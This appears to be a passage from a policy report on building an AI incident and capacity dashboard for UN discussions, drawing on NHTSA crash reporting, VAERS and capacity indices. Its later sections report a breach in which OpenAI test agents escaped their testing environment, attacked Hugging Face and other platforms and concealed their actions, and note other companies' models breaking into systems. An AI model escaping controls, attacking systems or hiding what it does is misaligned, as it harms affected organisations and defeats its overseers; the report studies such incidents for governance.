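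There is also a good case for the indices. According to the Geneva co-chair, fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, so whether a country has one is informative, and a government that has written down who is responsible for AI is probably easier to hold to account. Funders can also use indices to find gaps. The French development agency, AFD (2026), publishes one to guide investment in AI and finds a global average score of 53. The World Bank has used the IMF's scores to identify countries that do better than expected for their economies, whose neighbours could learn from them.

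In October 2025 the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, warned that most countries lack the ethical and regulatory structures to manage AI (Seow, 2025, *How the IMF used research to reveal weak AI ethics*). She may well be right, but the regulation part of the IMF's own index would be weak evidence for this, since it consists of perceptions of government and law in general.

Levy Yeyati's results for Latin America have a similar weakness. After he adjusted for income, countries in the region still scored about nine points lower on Oxford's index and six points lower on the IMF's. He attributes some of the shortfall to indicators that miss local strengths, such as Uruguay's digital public services, but a real lag would produce the same scores, and he accepts that the region is behind.

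One proposal is an index with a common base and optional tracks, so that a country could choose to be assessed on, for example, innovation or protecting workers. This would suit national planning but work less well at an international meeting, because governments could choose the tracks on which they look best. A dashboard would do better to show each indicator separately, with its date, and let readers who want a total set their own weights.

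### Pledged, delivered and achieved

Aid figures are easy to inflate because a promise, a payment and a result can all be counted as "support". *Pathways on Capacity Building*, a volume that grew out of a meeting of AI supervisors and researchers at UNESCO in May 2025, describes a shared need for the tools and knowledge to supervise AI and put broad principles into daily practice. If a donor funded a course on investigating AI incidents in response, the pledge, the payment and any improvement in regulators' skills could each be reported as support.

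| Stage | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | The donor promises $3 million to train 200 regulators | A signed agreement |
| Delivered | It spends $1.8 million; 140 people start and 110 finish | Accounts and attendance records |
| Achieved | A year later, 40 of them still work as regulators and can reconstruct a test incident from its logs; ten of these could do so before | The same test before and after, marked by an outsider |

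The donor can truthfully announce a programme for 200 people, but the region has gained 30 investigators, at a cost of $60,000 each, which may still be excellent value. A government deciding whether to repeat the course needs the last row. A dashboard that showed only the first row would overstate the gain almost sevenfold.

Real programmes usually publish figures for the earlier stages. Women Elevate, run by a UNESCO centre in Saudi Arabia, aims to train 25,000 women in AI over three years. According to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026), 29,000 had registered and 6,000 from 86 countries had finished after about a year. The programme also reports an 89% completion rate, which is probably the share of women who finished after starting the course, since 6,000 is only about 21% of those who registered. A dashboard would have to state the denominator, and would need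 another measure, such as what graduates do at work a year later, to fill in the "achieved" column.

Measures of access to computing should also separate pledges, delivery and achievements. The UN Development Programme planned to give cloud computing credits and advice to 20 established AI ventures and 100 younger ones between October 2025 and March 2026, according to its *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025). The pledge would be the value of the credits offered, the delivery would be the credits used before they expired, and the achievement would be a working product that the ventures could not otherwise have built. This help goes to companies, so it could raise a country's AI output without giving its regulator anything.

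Some of the largest proposals are not yet pledges. In September 2025, the UN Secretary-General presented options for voluntary funding of AI capacity building (IISD, 2025). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported in July that the UN would soon propose a specific fund. In November, participants at a summit in Barbados suggested regional pools of AI chips to give every country basic computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A dashboard should list these as "proposed", with no sum beside them.

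### What the UN collects

The UN already gathers some information on help with AI capacity through its AI Dialogue Partnerships Hub, which opened in May 2026. Governments, companies and others submit initiatives, and the UN checks each one against eligibility criteria before listing it. By the Geneva meeting, the Hub had more than 350 entries.

That number measures interest more than help, because the entries include commitments and announcements as well as initiatives. A promise to hold a workshop and a scheme that has trained thousands of people can each count as one entry. Two partners might also describe the same project separately, although the review could catch this.

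Contributors to the Hub can add progress to their entries through 2027, according to the invitation from the United Nations in Cambodia. But updates are voluntary and self-reported, so the Hub isn't a dependable record of what has been delivered. An entry that hasn't changed since June 2026 might describe a cancelled project or a successful one whose staff were too busy to update it.

The UN's other project is the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which links universities and AI centres. Fourteen countries had put forward institutions by February 2026. Representatives from 19 countries and organisations signed its cooperation framework in Geneva on 5 July, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). Later that month, Secretary-General António Guterres said the network had more than 20 member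 countries.

The network has yet to do most of its planned work, which includes developing training programmes, promoting open computing infrastructure and sharing knowledge. Individual members have been active for longer. The centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, for example, has taught officials from poorer countries about AI ethics and security governance. A dashboard should credit that training to Fudan, not the network, or the same course could appear twice.

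Members have also begun to record the services they could offer one another. Each centre fills in an "offer sheet", and Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026) mentions a list of resources among the arrangements that the university's centre helped to draft. These records would help a delegate looking for a trainer, but they cover only what the centres offer. The delegate would also want to know which requests the centres met and which they turned down, and no public record of this has been found.

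A third effort, from outside the UN, is the Global AI Progress Hub, which the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, announced in July 2026. Organisations can use it to report their progress against a common framework, which should make entries easier to compare than those in the Partnerships Hub. The Progress Hub is more about responsible conduct by organisations than aid to countries.

The Partnerships Hub could be much more informative if each entry also showed the amount promised, the deadline, the amount delivered so far, the result, and who checked it. Outside checks might be too expensive for small contributors, so the UN could reserve them for the largest entries and mark the rest "self-reported".

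### Could the country investigate an incident?

Most of the indicators above have little to do with investigating incidents. Tracing an inquiry from the first warning to the repair shows which ones are relevant and where they stop being useful.

| Task | What the country needs | Closest existing indicator | What the indicator leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear about the incident | A contact point that people know and staff watch | Governance pillar (Oxford Insights) | Whether anyone reads the messages |
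| Get the evidence | A legal power to demand logs | Governance pillar; RAM report | Whether a foreign developer would comply |
| Understand the system | Investigators who can test AI | Science graduates and digital skills (IMF) | How many work for the regulator |
| Repeat the failure | Access to the model and enough computing power | Large computing clusters | Rented machines and access to the model |
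| Have it fixed | An authority that can impose penalties | Government effectiveness (IMF) | Any experience with AI cases |

Membership of a technical network is another sign of a country's AI capacity. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* describes a group formed in November 2024 to share methods for testing AI. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Members presumably have contacts they can consult when a model behaves unexpectedly. But testing a model before release differs from investigating what an agent did after deployment, and many countries outside the group may have capable investigators in their cybersecurity agencies.

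Collecting the missing facts directly would be better. A government could state whether it has a round-the-clock contact for AI incidents, which law lets it demand logs, how many of its staff can analyse them and how many AI incidents it investigated last year. The answers would fit on half a page, and dating each one would let readers see when it was out of date. Governments might exaggerate, and some would not want to publish that they have no such staff, since criminals could read the page too. Governments could therefore share the number of staff with each other in confidence and make the contact and the law public.

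A practical exercise would reveal more about a country's AI capacity than a questionnaire. An outside body could give regulators who volunteer the same redacted logs from an old incident and record how many days each took to establish what had happened. A small island state would probably do badly at this alone, and it would be wasteful for every such state to employ its own specialists. For these states, it may be more useful for the dashboard to list any signed agreement with a neighbour's laboratory, including how soon the laboratory has promised to send someone.

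## How a live dashboard checks, corrects and publishes data

The people running a dashboard of incidents and capacity would have to decide every day which reports to show and how far readers should trust them. The process below is a proposal, but most of its steps are already in use, mainly at the AIID and at US agencies that publish reports about cars and medicines.

Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant tells a man to take his blood thinner twice a day instead of once. He ends up in hospital, and his daughter reports it on Monday 1 March 2027.

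### One report, from arrival to display

The times in this table are rough estimates for a dashboard with a small full-time staff.

| Step | Who could do it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Intake: number the report, check that it has a date and a country | Software | Minutes |
| Matching: look for the same event in existing records | Software suggests, an editor decides | One day |
| Checking: open the sources, ask the company and the regulator | An editor | Two to five days at first, months for a full check |
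| Status label | An editor, and a second one for deaths | An hour |
| Redaction: remove personal or dangerous detail | A privacy or security specialist | One day |
| Publication | Software | Minutes |
| Correction | An editor | Within a week of new evidence |

On Tuesday the software finds a local news story about a patient harmed by "the chemist's computer". The town and week match, but the story gives his age as 71 and his daughter gives it as 73. An editor calls the newspaper, learns that the reporter guessed, and links both reports to one record. She should be able to undo the link later, because if the reports describe different events, merging them would remove a real victim from the count.

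The specialist then deletes the man's name and replaces his town with the region. If an agent broke into a server, the page could describe the harm at once but leave out the method until the server's owner has fixed the flaw.

Four status labels would cover most records:

| Label | Meaning | A case that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged | Somebody claims it, and nobody independent has checked | The pharmacy report in its first week |
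| Confirmed | The responsible party admits it, or an independent person has examined the evidence | The Hugging Face breach |
| Disputed | Somebody with relevant evidence contests an important part | The alleged attack on RubyGems |
| Withdrawn | The evidence no longer supports the record | Suspected AI cheating in South Korean medical exams |

Editors should label how well the event and the AI's role have each been verified. A hospital can confirm in a day that it admitted a patient, but establishing what an AI assistant told him may take weeks. Most entries in the OECD's incident monitor, AIM, would start as "alleged" on both points because the OECD does not independently verify the articles behind them.

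The pharmacy record might then develop like this:

| Version | Date | What changed | Event | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 March | First publication | Alleged | Alleged |
| 2 | 15 March | Hospital confirms the admission; pharmacy produces a record of correct advice | Confirmed | Disputed |
| 3 | 20 April | Regulator reads the full log and finds the wrong dose in a later message | Confirmed | Confirmed |

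Readers should be able to open all three versions. A withdrawn record should keep its page, with the reason for the withdrawal, but be excluded from the totals. If the editors deleted it, anyone who had cited it would find a dead link.

### Speed against accuracy

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use. Companies originally had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Since June 2025, they have had five days.

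NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains the change. The one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, yet the agency often didn't follow up until several days later. Some commenters also argued that rushing made the reports less accurate. NHTSA now estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year on all this reporting, down from 31,319, but the drop also reflects the removal of duplicate reports and better estimates of the hours.

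The deadline for a report should depend on how soon somebody will act on it. If an AI agent is still inside a hospital's network, the hospital needs a phone call within the hour, but the report to the dashboard can come a week later.

A live total keeps changing even after a week. One delegate might note 36 incidents for the first quarter, and another might find 40 ten days later. Both would be right, but they could waste half a session on the difference. Editors can prevent this by publishing a **frozen release** beside the live page, a dated, numbered copy that they never alter, so that everyone can cite the same figure. If they find an error in it, they issue a revised edition with a new date.

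NHTSA does this for road crashes in general. Its *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* (2025) has a report number and a suggested citation, and came out in August 2025, 20 months after the end of the year it covers. The previous edition, *Traffic Safety Facts 2022* (2025), is marked "April, Revised".

Twenty months is too slow for AI, but freezing the data very early would leave out many incidents that are reported late. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents in the AIID. A release for the New York meeting in May 2027 could treat the 2025 figures as final and mark those for 2026 as provisional.

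The editors could also estimate how incomplete the provisional figures are. If 60% of a year's incidents had usually been reported by the same point in earlier years, a provisional count of 30 would suggest a final count of about 50. That estimate would be too high if reporting had become faster, so the page should also show the provisional count.

Dashboards also need to label commentary. Abraham and colleagues report that an AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and that four days later a headline in *The Guardian* attributed a similar finding to a "study". A delegate could easily have repeated that headline in a speech.

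### What NHTSA's crash reports can show

NHTSA's crash reporting system already has several features that an AI dashboard would need. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies must report on time whether or not they have verified the information or agree with it. When a company updates a report, the report keeps its number but gets a new version number. A separate number links reports about the same crash. The agency publishes new data every month and archives the older files.

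The data still take a lot of work to use. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) set out to compare driverless cars with human drivers, using reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers.

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Records in NHTSA's files | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
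| Usable reports of public-road crashes with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would probably, or perhaps, have reported to the police | 159 |
| Crashes among these involving a Waymo car with no driver | 64 |

The researchers removed the duplicates and then read the companies' written accounts to judge how serious each crash was. Starting from the first row would have given more than ten times as many "crashes" as starting from the fourth.

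Only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or roughly 1.3 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 901,525 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.1 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and slightly higher than the human rate in Austin, where there were few crashes. The result depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes a person would report, although studies using other methods also favoured Waymo.

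Before the study came out, IIHS (2026) told NHTSA that researchers could not get usable results just by downloading the file and running a program. It asked for one up-to-date record per crash, identification numbers that never change or go missing, and monthly mileage by location. The third depends on companies, but an AI dashboard should build in the first two from the start, because fixing them later took these researchers so much reading.

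NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted the counts for the number of vehicles or the distance they travel. It also warns that some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars almost immediately, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. A company with better monitoring can therefore report more crashes even if its cars are no more dangerous.

People compared the raw counts anyway. NHTSA's first release, on 15 June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. Teslas accounted for 273 of them and Hondas for 90. *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* (Stumpf, 2022) reported the figures that day, and its headline encouraged readers to compare the systems' safety.

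Two senators called the Tesla figure "staggering" and the industry "out-of-control" in a letter published the same day (Office of U.S. Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2022). The letter gave no figure for cars or miles. In *Government Says Tesla Has the Most Automated Crashes*, Kelley Blue Book objected that such coverage lacked context and noted that NHTSA's head had cautioned reporters.

The count alone could not show that Tesla's system was more dangerous than Honda's. The senators may still have been right to worry about Tesla, and asking NHTSA to investigate was a proper use of such reports.

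### What vaccine reports add

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies run, has had the same trouble for decades. Anyone can report a health problem that follows a vaccination. The VAERS guide explains that the system accepts every report without judging whether the vaccine was responsible, because the agencies want to hear about side effects that nobody yet suspects. VAERS also receives reports of only a small fraction of the problems that occur.

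Ellenberg, who oversaw VAERS at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 1993 to 2004, told The Washington Informer that people had misused its data "from the very beginning". Campaigners looked for the vaccine batches with the most reports and published them as potentially more toxic "hot lots". But a larger batch usually gets more reports even if it is just as safe, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* states that VAERS does not contain the number of people vaccinated.

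The number of reports can also rise or fall with media attention, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, which adds that most of the events scientists investigate turn out not to be associated with vaccination.

In March 2026 the FDA launched a single live dashboard for reports about the products it regulates. It had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, and now publishes them in real time instead of quarterly. The dashboard includes VAERS data, and reports about medical devices were due to follow in May.

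Faster publication did not make the reports more reliable. The FDA tells users that the reports are unverified and cannot be used to establish how often a problem occurs. According to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, a pop-up notice that users must accept before entering also rules out using the data alone to compare products or follow rates over time.

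Such a notice can also be misused. Reed Smith, a law firm that represents drug and device companies, points out that experts for injured patients will have accepted its warning before using the data, which helps the companies' lawyers challenge those experts. A cluster of similar reports can still be a good reason to investigate.

An AI dashboard would do better to print the limits of its data on the chart itself than in a pop-up, which most people probably click through without reading. It would also be better without a button that sorts countries by number of incidents.

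The dashboard should also mark changes of method on the chart. In May 2025 the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) began publishing follow-up reports as well as first reports, so its public files suddenly grew even though the extra reports described events already in the system.

### Two countries, one misleading count

Joining incident data to capacity data is the hardest part of the design, because a country's capacity affects how many of its incidents anyone notices. Mengesha and colleagues say that one of the main problems with raw counts is that people treat missing data as an absence of harm. They also note that news-based databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English.

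Take two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, where AI systems decide claims for welfare benefits. Each wrongful rejection counts as one incident.

| | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided by AI | 2 million | 1 million |
| Wrongful rejections per 10,000 claims | 5 | 20 |
| Actual wrongful rejections | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that reaches the dashboard | 6% | 0.6% |
| **Recorded incidents** | **60** | **12** |
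| Recorded incidents per 10,000 claims | 0.3 | 0.12 |

Belmar's system is four times as likely as Arden's to reject someone wrongly, but a map of recorded incidents would show Arden as five times worse. Arden would still look two and a half times worse if the map showed incidents per claim. This is because Arden has a regulator, local reporters and a complaints line, while most of Belmar's victims have nobody to tell.

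If an analyst used Belmar's capacity score to correct its count, the result would mostly reflect her guess about the share of incidents that reached the dashboard, because neither the IMF nor Oxford Insights designed its index to measure that share. She would estimate 600 wrongful rejections if she assumed a share of 2%, but 6,000 if she assumed 0.2%.

A random audit would be much better. If outsiders checked 10,000 claims in each country, they should find about five wrongful rejections in Arden and 20 in Belmar, whether or not any victim had complained. Audits suit decisions that leave a record, but they would be far less useful for rare events such as break-ins by AI agents.

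If Belmar opens a complaints line and appoints a regulator, and its recorded share rises to Arden's 6%, its count will go from 12 to 120 even if no more people are harmed. A ranking would then move Belmar from best to worst in the year it started to deal with the problem. Similarly, the FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview* attributes the growth in medical device reports mainly to better reporting.

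The dashboard could instead give each country a page that shows the count together with the effort behind it:

| Panel | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents, provisional | 60: 41 confirmed, 15 alleged, 4 disputed | 12: 2 confirmed, 10 alleged |
| Claims decided by AI | 2 million | Not published |
| Who looks for incidents | Regulator, press, complaints line | One charity |
| Languages searched | Both main languages | One of three |
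| Can the regulator demand logs? | Yes | No regulator |
| How to read the count | Partial; compare with Arden's earlier years if reporting was steady | Too incomplete to interpret |

The dashboard would list countries in alphabetical order. A world map could use colour to show how thoroughly each country has been searched for incidents, with the counts shown only on the country pages. Each zero would need an explanation, such as "searched, none found", "not searched" or "reports exist but are not public".

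Some governments will object that they want comparisons, and that Belmar could hide its failures behind the label "too incomplete to interpret". The second objection is serious, because Belmar might prefer that label to an honest count of 120. The page should therefore show the missing regulator and the unsearched languages as prominently as the incidents, so that a government gains nothing by keeping its count low. Two countries could still be compared where both had a random audit or similar mandatory reports.

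### Who sees what, and who may reply

Some details that investigators need would endanger people if everyone could read them. Three levels of access would deal with most cases.

| Level | What it adds | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Summary, status, version history, reasons for redactions | Names, addresses, working methods of attack |
| Affected governments | Company contacts, open flaws in their own networks | Who made the report, private messages |
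| Investigators | Logs and technical files for one case, under a written agreement | Data about unrelated users |

The middle level should not extend to all 193 UN members, because a secret flaw shared that widely would soon become public. It should also protect the person who made the report, who may be a journalist or an official in a country that punishes people for such reports.

A dashboard can keep detailed records restricted, but it should publish corrections. Until May 2025 the public VAERS files contained only first reports, so the public worked from the least reliable version of the data while the agencies' reviewers could use the follow-ups.

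NHTSA's experience shows how redaction can go wrong. Companies can ask the agency to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating where its system was meant to work, and the written account of the crash. The agency withholds these fields until its chief counsel rules on the request.

*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports and redacts the written account in 99.9% of its own. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs.

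The public fields still include the city, month, model, speed and time of day. Lambert and his colleagues at the news site Electrek have used these to match records to fatal crashes that local media had covered as ordinary accidents. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches. A system can be engaged during a crash without causing it, and the missing accounts might have helped to show whether it did.

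So the redactions removed what safety researchers most needed without keeping the crashes anonymous. IIHS has asked NHTSA to forbid companies from redacting whole accounts. An AI dashboard could adopt that rule and state a reason and an expiry date for every redaction. In a very small country, it might also have to leave out the victim's age and the month of the incident, because neighbours could use them to identify the victim.

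Companies and governments should have a right of reply. A company could get five working days to comment before an editor marks a record "confirmed". Its reply would appear beside the record, but the company could not block publication. A government would have the same right of reply to data on its AI capacity.

If a company denies an incident without giving evidence, the label should not change to "disputed". Otherwise, companies would have a reason to deny every incident. If the evidence is secret, the company could show it to an investigator, who would state publicly whether it supports the denial.

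### When a figure becomes a target

Once funding or reputation depends on a published figure, people will try to improve it in the easiest way. NHTSA's rules make this possible because a company must update its report when it receives new information but does not have to look for it. A company that asks few questions can therefore keep a cleaner record than one that investigates.

Under another NHTSA rule, a crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so the crash still appears in the data if the system returned control to the driver just before impact. A similar rule for AI agents could count harm that occurs soon after a person takes over from the agent.

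Governments could game the capacity figures. If countries score higher for having a contact point for AI incidents or for opening more investigations, a ministry could publish an email address that nobody checks, and a regulator could open dozens of trivial investigations. Developers could also file thousands of harmless near misses to look candid, and campaigners could submit the same event hundreds of times.

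The dashboard's staff could send unannounced test messages to each contact point and publish how long each reply took. They could show the number of investigations beside the number that reached a finding, and count events instead of submissions. Each month, they could also recheck a few randomly chosen records against the original sources. These checks cost money, and a determined ministry might learn to recognise the test messages, so the staff would need to keep changing them.

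## How the data could be used in intergovernmental meetings

The Global Dialogue has fixed dates, short speaking times and no vote at the end. For a delegate who wants to use incident and capacity data there, the timing and form of the data therefore matter almost as much as their quality.

### How the Global Dialogue works

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel in one resolution, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. Both follow from the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. The resolution names seven themes, and the organisers of the Geneva session sorted them into four clusters:

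- the opportunities and wider implications of AI, including its social, economic and cultural effects;
- AI divides, including capacity-building, access and digital foundations;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including how well different countries' rules work together;
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight.

A UN member and an outside organisation or expert co-chaired each cluster. The United Nations counted more than 3,000 participants in Geneva, including delegations from 163 countries.

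The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the session, and their summary came out in September. It contains their own observations, so no government had to accept its wording. Rival governments can attend such a meeting without having to agree to a text they dislike. But a sentence in the summary is only weak evidence that governments agree with it.

The 2027 co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder job. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that they must also hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These consultations are the closest the process comes to a negotiation, and their results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

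The schedule after that is less clear. The UN describes the Dialogue as a recurring annual event, but Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that participants at an expert meeting in July understood the current mandate to cover only one more session. The Panel has a three-year term. A plan to check progress in May 2028 should therefore not depend on a Dialogue taking place that year.

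### Where evidence can enter

| Stage | What happened for Geneva | What a dashboard could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Written submissions | The UN closed them on 30 April 2026, 67 days before the session | A dated copy of the data |
| Choice of subtopics and questions | Organisers consulted governments, UN bodies and others | Gaps in the data that governments could fill |
| Scientific Panel's report | The Panel launched it on 1 July and presented it at the session | Checked cases for the Panel to assess |
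| Statements in the room | Speakers had a few minutes each | One or two figures per country |
| Co-chairs' summary | It appeared in September | Short wording on definitions or reporting |
| Consultations before the 2027 review | None, as this stage is new | Options for a shared definition and for contact points |

The best time to introduce dashboard data is probably when the meeting's questions are being chosen, because a figure is far more useful when it answers one of those questions. By the time delegates speak, most are reading from a prepared statement. In the Geneva session on safety, moderators gave panellists three minutes each, and the organisers set microphones to switch off when a speaker's time ran out. The representative of the Universal Postal Union was cut off this way just as he began to describe what his organisation was doing.

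In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), the co-chairs of that session, Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, call for a formal channel for scientific evidence from the Panel into the Dialogue before May. The Panel already has to present its findings at every session, so a channel would add most if it reached the consultations, where governments will be working on an agreed text. The Panel would then need to contribute months before its annual report comes out.

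### What speakers in Geneva said about incidents

Like Costa Rica, the United Arab Emirates asked for compatible incident reporting, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. Its adviser pointed out that when AI fails in one country, nothing guarantees that regulators elsewhere will learn of it before the same thing happens to them. She added that there was no legal duty to report. This was too strong, since the EU and California already required reporting, though neither was obliged to pass the reports on to a country like hers.

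Latvia also wanted reporting to cover attacks on data. While gathering training data for a European language model, its developers had to filter out millions of articles from a disinformation network. They had no channel for warning other developers who might be using the same articles. Few incident databases would capture this, because the damage occurs later, in another developer's model.

Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, argued that incident reports should record who was harmed and their demographic details. Otherwise, investigators may understand how the model failed but not know who needs a remedy. A speaker for the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology wanted reporting to work at the grassroots level.

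Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, warned that the same term can mean different things in different rules. When his company tried to use AI to match sets of rules, it found that "transparency" meant explaining a model's decisions under one standard but keeping evidence such as logs under the EU's law. The different definitions of "near miss" could cause the same problem. Governments would need to compare what each rule requires a company to do, because matching the terms alone could hide the difference.

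Incident reporting is not among the summary's main conclusions. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: the promise and implications of AI, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The last of these mentions "interoperable approaches", which could include incident reporting but does not commit anyone to it.

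Capacity was much more prominent, featuring in the first area and dominating the second. This fits Tanner and colleagues' account of the consultations before Geneva, in which governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A page that combined the two kinds of data might attract many delegates with its capacity figures and also show them the incidents.

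### The Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach

The Scientific Panel's first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach, is the clearest case so far of incident evidence reaching a UN meeting. The Panel released it on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly's High-Level Week.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. The Panel concluded that more capable agents may become better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. It described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar risks, but made no recommendations and gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It observed that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern,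 which is a good reason to share incident reports.

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio identified three conditions that came together in the breach: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions.

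Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as an unexplained technical problem and neglected company liability. They also question why the Panel chose this case first, and criticise the Panel's lack of transparency.

The first complaint is partly fair. The Panel did mention poor security, but OpenAI's on-call staff also decided to let the test continue after an alert in June, and a government would want to know who was responsible for that decision. METR's evidence about the agents' motives still matters, because poor supervision alone would not explain why so many of them joined the attack. An incident record should give both causes. Publishing a list of candidate incidents, with the reasons for selecting one, would answer much of the criticism about the choice of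 case.

The Panel needed METR's reading of the agents' transcripts for this brief, and a dashboard's totals would have added little. AIM had an entry for the breach two months earlier, but it also has a second, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated a week after the first, so a delegate who counted entries would count the breach twice. The first entry also classes the breach as disruption of critical infrastructure, which is debatable for a platform that shares AI models.

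Two days after the brief's release, Bengio addressed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for accurate and rapid systems to report and classify incidents. But the United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

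No government is publicly known to have made a decision because of the brief. The EU had been talking to OpenAI about the breach since July, and the White House demanded incident reports in October because of Anthropic's visa applications. Officials may have read the brief and changed their minds privately, but that possibility is weak grounds for claiming a result.

### Incident sharing in other forums

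Smaller groups have gone further than the Dialogue, although mostly in discussion. When the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, met in Évian in June 2026, their discussions of AI covered incident sharing, according to Tanner and colleagues. The leaders adopted nine declarations, but none mentioned the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own code of conduct and reporting scheme for AI developers. The OECD runs that reporting scheme, and experts at the July meeting described efforts to spread the OECD's existing incident taxonomy alongside it. If developers adopted the taxonomy, their reports would be easier to compare with AIM's entries.

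At the India summit in February 2026, the co-chairs of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group hosted by the OECD, promised in a joint statement to turn shared principles into practical tools, and linked to the OECD's dashboards (GPAI, 2026). Linking to a dashboard does not oblige members to supply data for it. The Athens Roundtable, a yearly meeting on AI and the rule of law convened by the non-profit The Future Society, brings together officials, companies and researchers. Participants can test ideas about incident sharing there, but the Roundtable has no power to require it.

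The most specific text is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), issued in Paris on 9 November and signed by nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Hugging Face. The signatories recognise the value of agreeing how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and early signs of serious harm. Policymakers also promise secure channels for whistleblowers.

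The commitment is loose. The signatories have not agreed to create a new mechanism for cooperation, only that it is worth exploring whether one would help. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, whose models also broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. Sierra Leone is the only African signatory. Still, unlike the areas of convergence in the Geneva summary, the declaration names control incidents as something for governments to share.

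### What health and nuclear rules offer

States already have duties to warn one another about outbreaks and nuclear accidents. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, a government must assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. It asks four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
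3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox, require notification every time. Each country also keeps an office that the WHO can reach at any hour.

The WHO can ask a state to verify a news story or a doctor's message without waiting for the government to report the event. The state should send at least a first reply within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice from Wuhan's health authorities and an online report about cases of pneumonia there. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January 2020, and Chinese officials provided it on 3 January.

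That was later than the rules allow, and the WHO can't penalize a slow or incomplete answer. But the WHO had an office to contact, a right to ask and a deadline, while a delegate who finds a worrying entry in AIM has none of these.

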